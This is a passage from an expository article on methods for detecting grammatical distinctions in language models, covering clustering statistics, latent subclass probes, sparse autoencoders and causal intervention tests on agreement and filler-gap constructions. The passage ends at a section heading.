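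- **A mismatch between the measurement and the claim.** The researcher measures how easily a classifier recovers the split and reports that the model has learned a construction.

Ordinary statistics can deal with the first problem, and null models can deal with much of the last. Non-identifiability is the deeper problem, according to the paper. If two splits fit the same embeddings equally well, more random networks won't help choose between them, so the researcher should report both.

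### Correcting for the number of splits tested

A search for unknown categories involves many tests. Just five clause types and 24 layers make 120 candidate splits. If none of them is real, about six will still have a p-value below 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.8%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 120 tests, a split needs a p-value below about 0.0004, which requires at least 2,399 random networks under the formula above. Yun and He (2024), in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*, apply the correction to all pairs among several clusters and find that it becomes more conservative as the number of clusters increases. They also warn that choosing a pair because of how it looks, such as the two closest clusters, is a further selection that the test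 must account for.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported splits, where Bonferroni limits the chance of making even one. Suppose the five clause types give these p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
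| 4 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni accepts only the first row. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts every row down to the last one whose p-value is within its limit, here the third. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for a list of candidates that will be tested further, but a claim about one particular split should meet the stricter Bonferroni standard.

Neighbouring layers give similar results, so treating them as 24 separate tests is wasteful. The researcher can instead take the best score across all layers of the trained network and compare it with the best score from each random network. This replaces 24 tests with one, and every network's best score is chosen from the same number of layers.

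### A protocol for the passive

The following protocol tests for a hidden division among English passives. The thresholds are my suggestions, and other values would be reasonable, but the researcher has to choose them before seeing any clusters.

The researcher collects 600 passives from texts not used for the original 100 and divides them into two halves that share no source texts. For each sentence, the researcher records the length, verb, tense, source text and whether it has a by-phrase. The researcher then takes embeddings from the last two layers of Pythia 1.4B, as in the original experiment, and reduces them to 20 directions chosen using other sentences. K-means sorts the first half into two clusters. The significance level is 0.01 because the researcher will repeat the protocol for all five clause types.

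| Check | Result that counts against the split | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster sizes | One cluster has fewer than 30 of the 300 sentences | No split, only outliers |
| Chen and Gao's test | *p* is 0.01 or more | No split |
| 999 simulated data sets from one population | *p* is 0.01 or more | No split |
| Clustering the second half separately | The two sets of centres agree on fewer than 90% of sentences | No split |
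| Recorded properties | They predict at least 90% of each cluster | A difference already known |
| 20 networks with trained word embeddings and random layers | On average, a classifier recovers at least 90% of each cluster | Not shown to come from the trained layers |

Failing one of the first four checks counts as "no split" only if the protocol could have found one. To test this, the researcher runs the same four checks on a mixture of 150 passives and 150 double object clauses. If the mixture passes and the two clusters match the two clause types, the protocol can detect a grammatical difference of that size, and a failure on the passives alone counts as "no split". If k-means divides the mixture by topic instead, the result for the passives is inconclusive. This could well happen, because clause type need not be the largest source of variation in an embedding.

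Even if the passives pass all six checks, the split might still reflect a difference in topic or style that nobody recorded. But passing would be enough to justify asking several hundred speakers whether they can see the split.

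## Finding categories with latent subclasses and sparse autoencoders

K-means divides sentences wherever their embeddings vary most, which may have little to do with grammar. Latent subclass learning instead restricts the search to one kind of linguistic information, while a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidate splits at once. Both methods have found divisions finer than the labels linguists use, but in most cases speakers already know the distinction and the labels just don't mark it.

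### Latent subclass learning

In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) trained probes on yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, date and so on). The training labels didn't include the type of entity. But the probe had to reach its answer through one of *N* hidden classes, and those classes are the candidate categories.

An ordinary yes-or-no probe computes one score from an embedding *x*. This one computes *N* scores, *W*₁*x* to *W*ₙ*x*, and combines them:

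P(yes) = σ(log *S*), where *S* = e<sup>*W*₁*x*</sup> + … + e<sup>*W*ₙ*x*</sup>

The function σ turns a score into a probability, which here simplifies to *S* / (1 + *S*). A high score in one class is therefore enough to give a high probability that the phrase is an entity, and the class with the highest score is the phrase's hidden class. A person's name might score high in class 2 and a date in class 5, and both would count as entities.

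The probe could also solve the task by putting every entity in the same class. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two penalties based on entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log *N* when all classes are equally likely:

- **Batch penalty:** log *N* minus the entropy of the average class probabilities over a batch of phrases. It is lowest when the batch as a whole uses every class equally.
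- **Instance penalty:** the average entropy of each phrase's own class probabilities. It is lowest when each phrase clearly belongs to one class.

Neither penalty works alone, as their results for named entities in BERT show:

| Penalties | Effective number of classes | Classes the probe hesitates between, per phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 1.45 |
| Batch only | 4.78 | 31.23 |
| Instance only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
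| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 |

The effective number of classes gives little weight to rare ones, so four equally common classes and a very rare fifth count as slightly more than four. The probe spread each phrase over nearly all 32 classes with only the batch penalty, and put everything in one class with only the instance penalty. Using both penalties gave 7 effective classes, compared with 9.7 in the annotation, but accuracy on the yes-or-no task fell from 96% to 88%.

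Michael and colleagues set *N* to 32 and got similar results with larger values. For each task they trained five probes, measured how well each pair agreed on the classes, and kept the probe that agreed best with the other four. This avoids reporting an unusual run, but a stable division may still be false, as with k-means.

### What the hidden classes contained

The researchers compared BERT with ELMo, an older language model, and found that some hidden classes closely matched labels the probe had never seen. ELMo's classes matched the names of people with an F-score of 0.81, and BERT's matched dates with an F-score of 0.70.

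Other classes combine parts of different labels. The annotation separates cardinal numbers like "three" from ordinals like "third", but both models separated small numbers from large ones, with the boundary at roughly seven, and grouped the small ones with the ordinals. Speakers know that four is less than forty, so only the annotation lacks this distinction. English grammar doesn't mark it, since "four days" and "forty days" behave alike, but another language's grammar could. In Russian, a noun after "two", "three" or "four" usually has a different ending from a noun after "five". The English models may separate the numbers simply because writers tend to spell out small numbers and use digits for large ones.

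The biggest difference from the annotation was in semantic roles, the parts that phrases play in an event. The annotation scheme, PropBank, numbers the main roles. ARG0 is roughly whoever does something, and ARG1 is roughly whatever it happens to. The annotation had 8.7 effective classes, while the probes found 22.4 in ELMo and 18.7 in BERT. The BERT probe scattered ARG1 over many classes, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.09. For an average ARG1 phrase, half of the phrases in its hidden class were also ARG1, but that class contained only 9% of all ARG1 phrases.

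Some of this scattering comes from the method, because the batch penalty favors using many classes and so is likely to split a common label. But the penalty doesn't determine the number of classes, since BERT's context-free word embeddings gave only 2.8 effective classes for semantic roles with the same settings. The other layers must have contributed something. The precision of 0.50 is a better reason for caution, because it means that half of what these classes contain is not ARG1, so they don't subdivide it neatly.

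Speakers probably have these finer roles too. Anyone who knows the verbs can tell the ARG1 of "kick", something kicked, from the ARG1 of "believe", something believed. PropBank defines its core roles separately for each verb, and other schemes, such as FrameNet, name finer roles.

Michael and colleagues call their method high in specificity and low in power. It is specific because a probe trained without labels for a category is unlikely to recover that category by chance, whereas an ordinary probe trained on those labels can succeed by fitting a weak pattern. It has low power because a model may well have categories that don't show up in the hidden classes, so failing to find a category is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

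The claim of high specificity applies to matches with known categories, and a distinction that only the model draws matches none of them. The small-number class is convincing because a person can see what its members have in common. If a class followed a distinction that people can't see, its members would look unrelated, and a sensible researcher would probably discard it.

### A missing label or a missing human distinction

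Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, looked at how a model trained on 104 languages represents the links between words. In a grammatical tree, "the" in "the dog" depends on "dog", and so on through the sentence. Chi and colleagues' probe learned a matrix *B* such that the squared distance between two words,

‖*B*(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖²

was close to the number of links between them in the tree, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the words' embeddings. The probe learned from which words were linked, but never saw what kind of link it was. The researchers then represented each link by the difference *B*(*h*₁ − *h*₂) between its two words and plotted 100,000 of these differences, from 11 languages, in two dimensions.

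The clusters largely matched the relations in Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme from which Dunn and Eida took their clauses. Some were finer:

| What the scheme puts together | What the model separated | Do speakers make the distinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbial modifiers | "Not" and its equivalents from other adverbs | Yes |
| Determiners | "The", "a", "my" and "this" from each other | Yes |
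| Adjectives | Those before the noun from those after it | Yes, in languages like French that have both |
| Definite articles | Those at the start of a sentence from the rest | They notice the position, but no rule of English grammar depends on it |

Negation is the clearest case of a missing label. The first version of Universal Dependencies had a separate relation for negation, which the second version dropped. A cluster of negation words would therefore match the annotation under the first version but count as a finer distinction under the second, even though speakers' knowledge of "not" did not change.

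The cluster of sentence-initial articles looks more like a distinction that speakers lack, but it may reflect only spelling, which speakers also know. The version of BERT in this study is case-sensitive, so "The" and "the" are different items in its vocabulary.

All these clusters are fairly tentative. Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters matched the annotation, and they drew their plots with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances. When they used principal components instead, they saw no clear pattern. A network with trained word embeddings but random layers gave much less coherent clusters, many of which corresponded to a single word, such as English "for" or French "pour". So the clusters do depend on the model's training, even if their exact boundaries may not be reliable.

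*Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) describes a better candidate for a distinction that speakers lack. It examines BERT's attention heads, which determine how strongly each word draws on the others. One head connected adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, and another connected them over longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". A similar pair of heads divided up the links between verbs and their objects. For speakers, "stable" modifies "economy" in the same way whether or not "green" comes between them.

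But two heads that do the same job at different distances don't amount to two grammatical categories. Later layers can combine the heads' outputs, and the best single head found the right noun for 90.6% of adjectives, while an average of up to four heads found it for 93.8%. The heads seem to handle a single relation at different distances. Distance would be a more interesting candidate for a grammatical distinction if later layers also represented near and far adjectives differently.

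### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites the embedding of each word as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. It does this in two steps:

1. The encoder computes an activation for every latent, *z* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds them up, *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂.

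Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … )

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the embedding. The second penalises active latents, so most of them stay at 0 for any given word. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest activations.

Each latent gives a candidate split between the words that activate it and the words that don't. The method needs no labels, but researchers have to choose the number of latents. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which made the method popular, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

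### Parts of speech in Llama-3-8B

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, checked how an SAE with 131,072 latents represents the 17 parts of speech in an annotated English corpus. For each part of speech, they trained a classifier on the latents and ranked the latents by their weight in the classifier. They then counted how many of the top-ranked latents they needed so that at least one of them was active on each of 95% of the words with that part of speech.

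The 17 categories together needed 498 latents, and 12% of these were used for more than one category. A classifier that used only these 498 had an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the whole SAE. Ordinary nouns needed 34 latents and proper nouns needed 60, with no single latent for nouns.

The groups overlap considerably. To measure this, Bondielli and colleagues defined the distinctiveness of a category such as nouns as

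(rate at which the noun group is active on nouns) / (sum of the rates at which all 17 groups are active on nouns)

A group is active if any of its latents is active. Distinctiveness would be 1 if only the noun group ever responded to nouns, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if all the groups responded equally. The average was 0.27. For nouns it was 0.34, so about two other groups were active along with the noun group on a typical noun.

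In a control where every word form got a random part of speech, accuracy was 0.54, so memorising words can explain a good part of the result but not all of it. The same kind of classifier reached 0.88 on Llama's word embeddings before the first layer, as high as on the SAE, so much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings of individual words. Bondielli and colleagues warn against reading too much into the small groups of latents for categories like determiners, because a few latents for particular words would be enough to cover "the", "a" and "this".

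The main result is a match with parts of speech, which are human categories. In short test sentences like "I saw the cute cat", several latents that were active on "I" looked like pronoun latents. But when the researchers put "1." in front of the sentence, those latents became active on "1" instead, so they turned out to be responding to the first token, whatever it was. Speakers also know which word comes first, but nobody would call "first word" a part of speech. Without the extra test, someone might have reported that Llama has a category of sentence-initial pronouns.

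### Dozens of latents for the word "the"

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, complain that SAEs tend to find features of particular words where more general ones would be useful. They searched the latent descriptions in one public SAE for "the" and list nearly 60 latents that respond to the word. Another SAE has a latent for "The" at the start of a sentence, much like the cluster in multilingual BERT.

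English speakers use "the" in several ways. "The sun" refers to the only one there is, "the dog" may refer to a dog already mentioned, and "the whale" can refer to whales in general. Some of the latents might correspond to these uses, which speakers also distinguish. Others might depend on the topic, the position in the sentence or the next word the model expects. Speakers probably don't have 60 grammatical categories of "the", but a list of latents doesn't show that the model does either.

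The usual descriptions are little help in telling the latents apart. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, has at least three for the word "the" in an SAE with 49,152 latents trained on the small version of GPT-2. A language model described them as "the definite article 'the'", "instances of the word 'the' in various contexts" and "instances of the word 'the'". A researcher would have to compare the sentences that activate each latent to find out whether they respond to different uses of the word.

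Making an SAE larger often produces several latents for what looks like one feature, which is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that is replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. It also cites a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent anything new. The rest represent much the same concepts, but more sparsely.

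A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate in some of the cases it seems to cover because a more specialised latent activates instead. For example, a latent for "the" might not activate at the start of a sentence. A researcher who looked only at the general latent could conclude that the model doesn't treat sentence-initial "the" as an article.

### Whether the split comes from the model or the autoencoder

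The penalty on activations can produce a split even when the model represents the general feature in a single direction. Suppose the embedding of "the" at the start of a sentence is the sum *a* + *b*, where *a* stands for the word and *b* for the position. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Two SAEs could reconstruct it perfectly:

| Latents in the SAE | Active latents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
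| One for "the", one for first position | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One for "the" in first position | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours latents that each represent a word in a particular position. For 1,000 words and 10 positions, an SAE would need 10,000 latents to represent every combination, but only 1,010 to represent words and positions separately. A larger SAE has enough latents to represent more of the combinations, so it has more kinds of "the" even though the language model hasn't changed.

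Alternatively, the model may have many separate directions for "the" that are close together, which a small SAE merges because it has too few latents. Both explanations predict the same latents in the larger SAE. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that methods of this type inevitably split hierarchies, so finding only "digits in base64" and "letters in base64" doesn't show that the model lacks the general category of base64, a way of writing data as text. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that an SAE can do well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

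Changing the size of the SAE helps a little in judging whether a division is real. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tried this on small networks trained on a simple task, which limits the number of meaningful features. As the SAE grew, the number of features levelled off with a reasonable sparsity penalty but kept rising with a very weak one. A division of the passives that appears only in the largest SAE, or only with a weak penalty, is therefore suspect. But English has far more features than a toy task, so a count that is still rising on English could mean that the SAE is too small.

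A comparison with a different tool is stronger evidence against SAEs and their relatives. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes VPD, a method that decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations. As the researchers gave VPD more components, the number that ever became active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also tried transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, with dictionary sizes of about 4,000 and 32,000. There, the number of active features rose roughly in proportion to dictionary size. If all the extra features were in the model, VPD should presumably have found more of them too. But 7,000 may not be the correct number either, because VPD has its own objective and might merge features that the model keeps separate.

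I would therefore treat a fine division found by a single SAE as an artifact of that SAE until an SAE of another size or a different method finds it too.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

SAEs also find interpretable latents in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Another language model described each latent in a sample, and the researchers tested how well each description predicted which words activated its latent. In the larger models, the scores were about the same for the trained network and the random copies. The scores fell almost to chance in a control where each word got a new random embedding every time it occurred.

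In the random copies, "the" still has the same embedding every time, and the random layers apparently preserve enough of it for an SAE to find. The latents from these copies mostly responded to one word or a handful of words. Latents in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, but those in the random copies did not.

A latent for "the" is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything. An SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights would show how many such latents to expect without training the model. Heap and colleagues argue that average scores for how well people or models can describe the latents don't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

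A latent that covers many different words is more convincing. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found latents in Llama-3-8B for number, gender and tense that work across languages. One of these latents was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the languages they studied that mark gender. A latent tied to particular word forms could hardly do that. Speakers already have these categories, but an equally general latent for a category they lack would be an excellent candidate. However, requiring a latent to work across languages would rule out any distinction found only in English.

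Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on real models but kept some parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when the researchers used the latents to edit what the model knew. A good score on these tests therefore can't show that an SAE has found the model's own categories.

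They also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reconstructed about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. SAEs may therefore miss unusual constructions, because a pattern like "a beautiful five days" is rare, and a model-only construction might be just as rare.

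### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What people must supply | What it tends to miss | Typical false discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Sentences and a number of clusters | Differences that account for little of the variation | A cut through one population |
| Latent subclass learning | Answers to a yes-or-no task | Categories unrelated to the task | A common category that the batch penalty has broken up |
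| Chi and colleagues' plots | Grammatical trees without relation labels | Differences between whole clauses | A gap created by the plotting method |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large amount of text and a number of latents | Rare categories | A word, a position or a product of the SAE's size |

For Dunn and Eida's passives, latent subclass learning is probably the best place to start. A researcher could train a probe to tell passive clauses from active ones and see how its 32 hidden classes divide the passives. This task would at least focus the search on what makes a clause passive rather than on whatever makes the embeddings vary most. But a passive often has a form of "be" and a word like "arrested", so the classes could just reflect which of these words appear. The classes also come from the embeddings, so training a second classifier to recover them would be as circular as it was for k-means.

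An SAE analyzes one word at a time, so it is awkward to use on whole clauses. Llama processes text from left to right, so its embedding of "boarding" in "boarding will be denied by the airline" can't reflect that the clause is passive. The researcher would have to look at latents on "denied" or later words. Latents worth keeping would be active on some passives and not others, across many verbs and topics. They would also reappear in SAEs of other sizes, but not in one trained on a copy of Llama with random weights. The researcher could then show speakers pairs of passives in which only one activates the latent.

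## Testing whether the model uses the distinction

A latent that passes all those checks may still have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, researchers change the latent, run the rest of the model on the altered embedding and see whether its predictions change.

### Encoded or used

Suppose an embedding contained only two numbers, *x* and *y*, both higher for plural nouns than for singular ones, and the later layers gave *y* a weight of zero. A probe could identify plurals perfectly from *y*, but setting *y* to its singular value would not change the verb the model predicts. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they have plenty of room for information the model doesn't use.

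Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding like *y* spurious and an encoding that the model relies on functional. To find a functional encoding of number in BERT, they tried to remove number from its embeddings:

1. Train a linear probe to tell singular from plural.
2. Remove the direction the probe uses. If its weights are θ, an embedding *r* becomes *r* − θ(θ · *r*) / ‖θ‖².
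3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe can find number.
4. Let BERT continue from the altered embeddings, and check whether it still prefers "goes" to "go" in "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies".

The removal made BERT's choices worse, so BERT relied on directions of this kind. But it used different directions for nouns and verbs, even though a single probe could read number almost perfectly from a mixture of the two. A researcher with only the probe's results would have wrongly concluded that BERT uses a single encoding of number for both.

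This method needs a task that the model can't do without the property. For grammatical number, the obvious task is verb agreement, but nobody knows in advance which predictions an unfamiliar distinction should affect. A researcher could start by shifting sentence embeddings in the direction from one group's average to the other's, and listing the words whose probabilities change most.

### Number agreement in Pythia-70M

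Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for the latents that make a model write "are" rather than "is" after "the men in the park". They trained SAEs on each part of Pythia-70M, a six-layer relative of the model that Dunn and Eida clustered. Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural:

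| Type of prompt | Example | The next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The dogs in the park" | dogs |
| Relative clause | "The dogs that the woman sees" | dogs |
| Inside a relative clause | "The lawyers that the minister" | minister |
| Long relative clause | "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for" | birds |

They first looked for latents whose values differed between the singular and plural prompts. Their separation score, Cliff's delta, compares a random plural prompt with a random singular one:

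δ = P(plural value is higher) − P(singular value is higher)

A score of 1 means every plural value is above every singular value, and 0 means neither tends to be higher. Latents with scores above 0.7 or below −0.7 were kept. Without ties, a score of 0.7 means the plural value is higher in 85% of comparisons between a plural and a singular value.

They then measured how strongly the model preferred singular verbs, using 367 pairs such as "says" and "say". For each pair, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the singular form's probability to the plural form's. A single pair like "is" and "are" would have been misleading, because a change in its probabilities might reflect tense more than number. The combined score gives less weight to verbs the model is unlikely to produce, and it penalises interventions that change how likely the model is to produce a verb at all.

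Finally, they gave each latent in a plural prompt the value it had in the matching singular prompt. If *B* is the preference for singular verbs, the strength of the swap is

(*B* after the swap − *B* for the plural prompt) / (*B* for the singular prompt − *B* for the plural prompt)

A strength of 1 means that changing only this latent makes the model treat the plural prompt like the singular one. The opposite swap was also made, and a latent counted as important if its strength was above 0.2 in either direction.

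More latents marked plural nouns than affected the verb when changed. Solinsky and Pakhomov give no total for the ones without an effect, so the proportion is unknown. They do list the important latents in the embedding layer, where words have no context yet, and they repeated that part of the search on two larger models:

| Model | Relative clause | Prepositional phrase | Inside a relative clause | Plural-to-singular strength of the main latent |
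|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.47 to 1.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

All of these latents except one in Llama were more active on plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. Their account of how the information travels through later layers is based only on Pythia-70M.

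The strengths of Pythia's eight latents in the relative-clause prompts add up to 3.60 for swaps from plural to singular, but only 0.79 for swaps from singular to plural. If the latents contributed independently, the strengths would add up to about 1 in both directions, so they can't be read as shares of the total effect. Removing one plural signal has a much larger effect than adding one, so a plural verb may depend on several signals being present together.

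### A separate signal for animate plurals

One latent in Pythia's first layer is especially active on animate plural nouns and is partly responsible for plural verbs. A similar latent in the embedding layer responds most to words like "men", "women" and "children" and to the names of many occupations. Changing it had a plural-to-singular effect with a strength of 0.53 to 0.56. Another embedding latent responds more to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks".

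English verb agreement ignores whether the subject is alive, since "the teachers are" and "the lamps are" follow the same rule. Speakers know that teachers are alive and lamps are not, so the possible model-only distinction is using separate agreement signals for the two kinds of noun. Agreement can depend on this difference in a human language such as Persian, where an inanimate plural subject can take a singular verb.

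However, Pythia does not separate people from objects cleanly. The word list for the "people" latent in the embedding layer also includes "firms", "hospitals" and "cities", and the list for the object latent includes "bees" and "ghosts". In the relative-clause prompts, where the printed examples have subjects like "men" and "dogs", changing the object latent had as strong an effect (0.53) as changing the people latent, so the object latent must also be active on many animate plurals.

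Both latents also make the same plural verbs more likely, so they may just be two ways of storing one grammatical category. The evidence that Pythia uses the distinction would be stronger if it made more agreement errors after "the lamps in the park" than after "the teachers in the park", with equally common nouns, and if changing these latents removed the difference. To count as a distinction that human speakers do not draw, the difference would also have to be absent from their errors.

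### A latent that changes the verb but normally does another job

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that raising the value of another latent, 4:mlp:961, on the last word of relative-clause prompts strongly and consistently produced plural verbs. (The name gives the layer, counting from 0, then the part of the layer and the latent's number.) This intervention alone would have suggested that Pythia uses the latent for agreement with the main subject.

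But when they left the prompts unaltered, the latent's value depended on the noun inside the clause. In "The dogs that the woman sees", the next verb has to agree with "dogs", but the latent's value depends on "woman". Pythia therefore doesn't use the latent for the agreement it seemed to explain. They concluded that a latent must also behave appropriately when the model runs normally, taking one range of values where it supposedly does its job and a separate range elsewhere.

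The latent 4:attn:429 is a better example of a latent that the model uses. It promotes plural verbs only when other words come between the subject and the verb. After a plural main subject, Pythia copies this latent onto every word of the relative clause. This interferes with agreement in "The boys that the mother", where the next verb should agree with "mother" but a plural signal from "boys" is still present. Removing the latent from the last word increased the preference for a singular verb and removed much of the interference. Reducing an error the model normally makes is particularly good evidence that it uses the latent, because damage alone would be unlikely to improve its grammar.

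### The transfer test

Suppose k-means has divided ordinary transitive clauses into groups A and B, and the split has passed the earlier checks. If the model processes both groups in the same way, an intervention developed on A should also work on B. A researcher could test this as follows:

1. **Choose a behaviour that both groups share.** After "Yesterday the editor praised", the model should predict an object, perhaps beginning with "the". After "Yesterday the editor sneezed", a full stop is more likely.
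2. **Form the groups from the text up to the verb.** Pythia reads from left to right, so a split that depends on the object can't affect whether the model predicts one.
3. **Fit an intervention on group A.** This means finding a direction *a*, of length 1, such that copying the "sneezed" prompt's value along *a* into the "praised" prompt makes the model predict a full stop. If *b* is the embedding to be changed and *s* is the other one, the new embedding is *b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*)*a*. Everything at right angles to *a* stays the same.
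4. **Test it on new sentences from both groups**, then repeat the process with a direction fitted on B.

The effect is the change in the log odds of a full stop against "the". With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Fitted on | Tested on | One shared mechanism | Two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| A | B | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| B | A | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| B | B | 6.0 | 6.0 |

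Transfer of over 90%, as in the third column, would suggest that the model doesn't use the split to predict an object, even if a probe can easily decode it. The model might still use the split for some other prediction. A failure to transfer, as in the last column, would suggest that the model has two ways of predicting an object where English has a single transitive construction, unless the failure has one of the causes discussed below.

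### Agreement with nearby and distant subjects

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) reported two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL. The study used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. When the verb came right after the subject, switching the subject between singular and plural changed the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 in GPT-2, depending on the model's size. The switch had almost no effect in models with random weights.

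They then changed one neuron at a time, giving it the value it would have had with the other form of the subject, and compared the effects of the most influential 5% of neurons in each layer. With the subject right before the verb, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects grew towards the top layers. With even one adverb in between, as in "The kids gently admire", they peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. A third model, XLNet, showed a single pattern for all structures.

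Speakers apply the same agreement rule whether or not the subject is next to the verb, so two mechanisms in a model would be a candidate model-only distinction. But Finlayson and colleagues compared where the effects occurred and did not transfer an intervention from one structure to the other. The difference might come from the position of the subject. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the embedding of the last one. If that word is an adverb, attention has to copy the subject's number to it before the top layer, and changing a neuron at the subject in a later layer has no effect. If they changed the neurons at the subject, a single rule could produce both patterns. XLNet would fit this explanation too, because it predicts each word from a separate blank position, even when the subject comes right before the verb. Pythia's 4:attn:429 is better evidence that a model does something extra when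 the subject and verb are apart.

### Constructions with a gap

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is understood as the object of "liked". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after the verb the gap. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, ran a transfer test on seven constructions of this kind, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Their main model was Pythia 1.4B, the one Dunn and Eida clustered. The training set for each construction had 200 sentences plus their minimal pairs, and the test set had 400 more.

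A direction fitted on all the constructions except one also worked on the one left out. In single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger than in both controls at every position tested. One control used subject-verb agreement. The other contrasted transitive with intransitive verbs, so it had the same possible next words but no filler. This second control helps rule out the possibility that the intervention merely makes a full stop more likely.

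They also varied whether the missing object was animate. Their regression implies these average effects at the verb, in log odds:

| | Same animacy as in training | Different animacy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction included in training | 11.55 | 7.09 |
| Construction left out | 10.83 | 6.77 |

Leaving out the construction reduced the effect by at most 0.72, which was not significant, while changing animacy reduced it by more than 4. At the verb, animacy affected the model more than the differences between constructions did, although the usual analyses of these constructions give animacy no important role. This is a second possible model-only distinction involving animacy. However, changing animacy also changed "who the man liked" to "what the man built", and the alternative to a full stop from "him" to "it". The direction may have transferred poorly because it was partly specific to these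 words.

Interventions fitted on common constructions also tended to transfer to rare ones more than the other way around, though relative clauses were an exception. Fitting a direction on only the more common half of a split could therefore give a different answer from fitting it on only the other half.

### Transfer between languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) fitted directions in one language and tested them in others. They used 15 languages, four models and three phenomena: verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and constructions with a gap. Not every phenomenon was available in every language.

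One control kept the prompts but replaced the possible next words with unrelated ones. For example, the intervention should not make the model switch between "dog" and "run" after "The man/men beside the car". Another control applied each direction to a different phenomenon. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than both controls at every position and in every model.

The effect was weaker between less similar languages. Each additional standard deviation of grammatical distance was associated with a drop of 0.32 to 1.04 in log odds. Graded results like these make it hard to tell whether the model uses one mechanism or two. Beating the controls shows that the languages share something, but not that transfer is complete.

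Even a clear failure wouldn't show which category was missing. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual as well as a singular and a plural. An intervention fitted on English number might work less well in Arabic, but we couldn't tell from that result alone that the dual was the reason.

### Backup pathways

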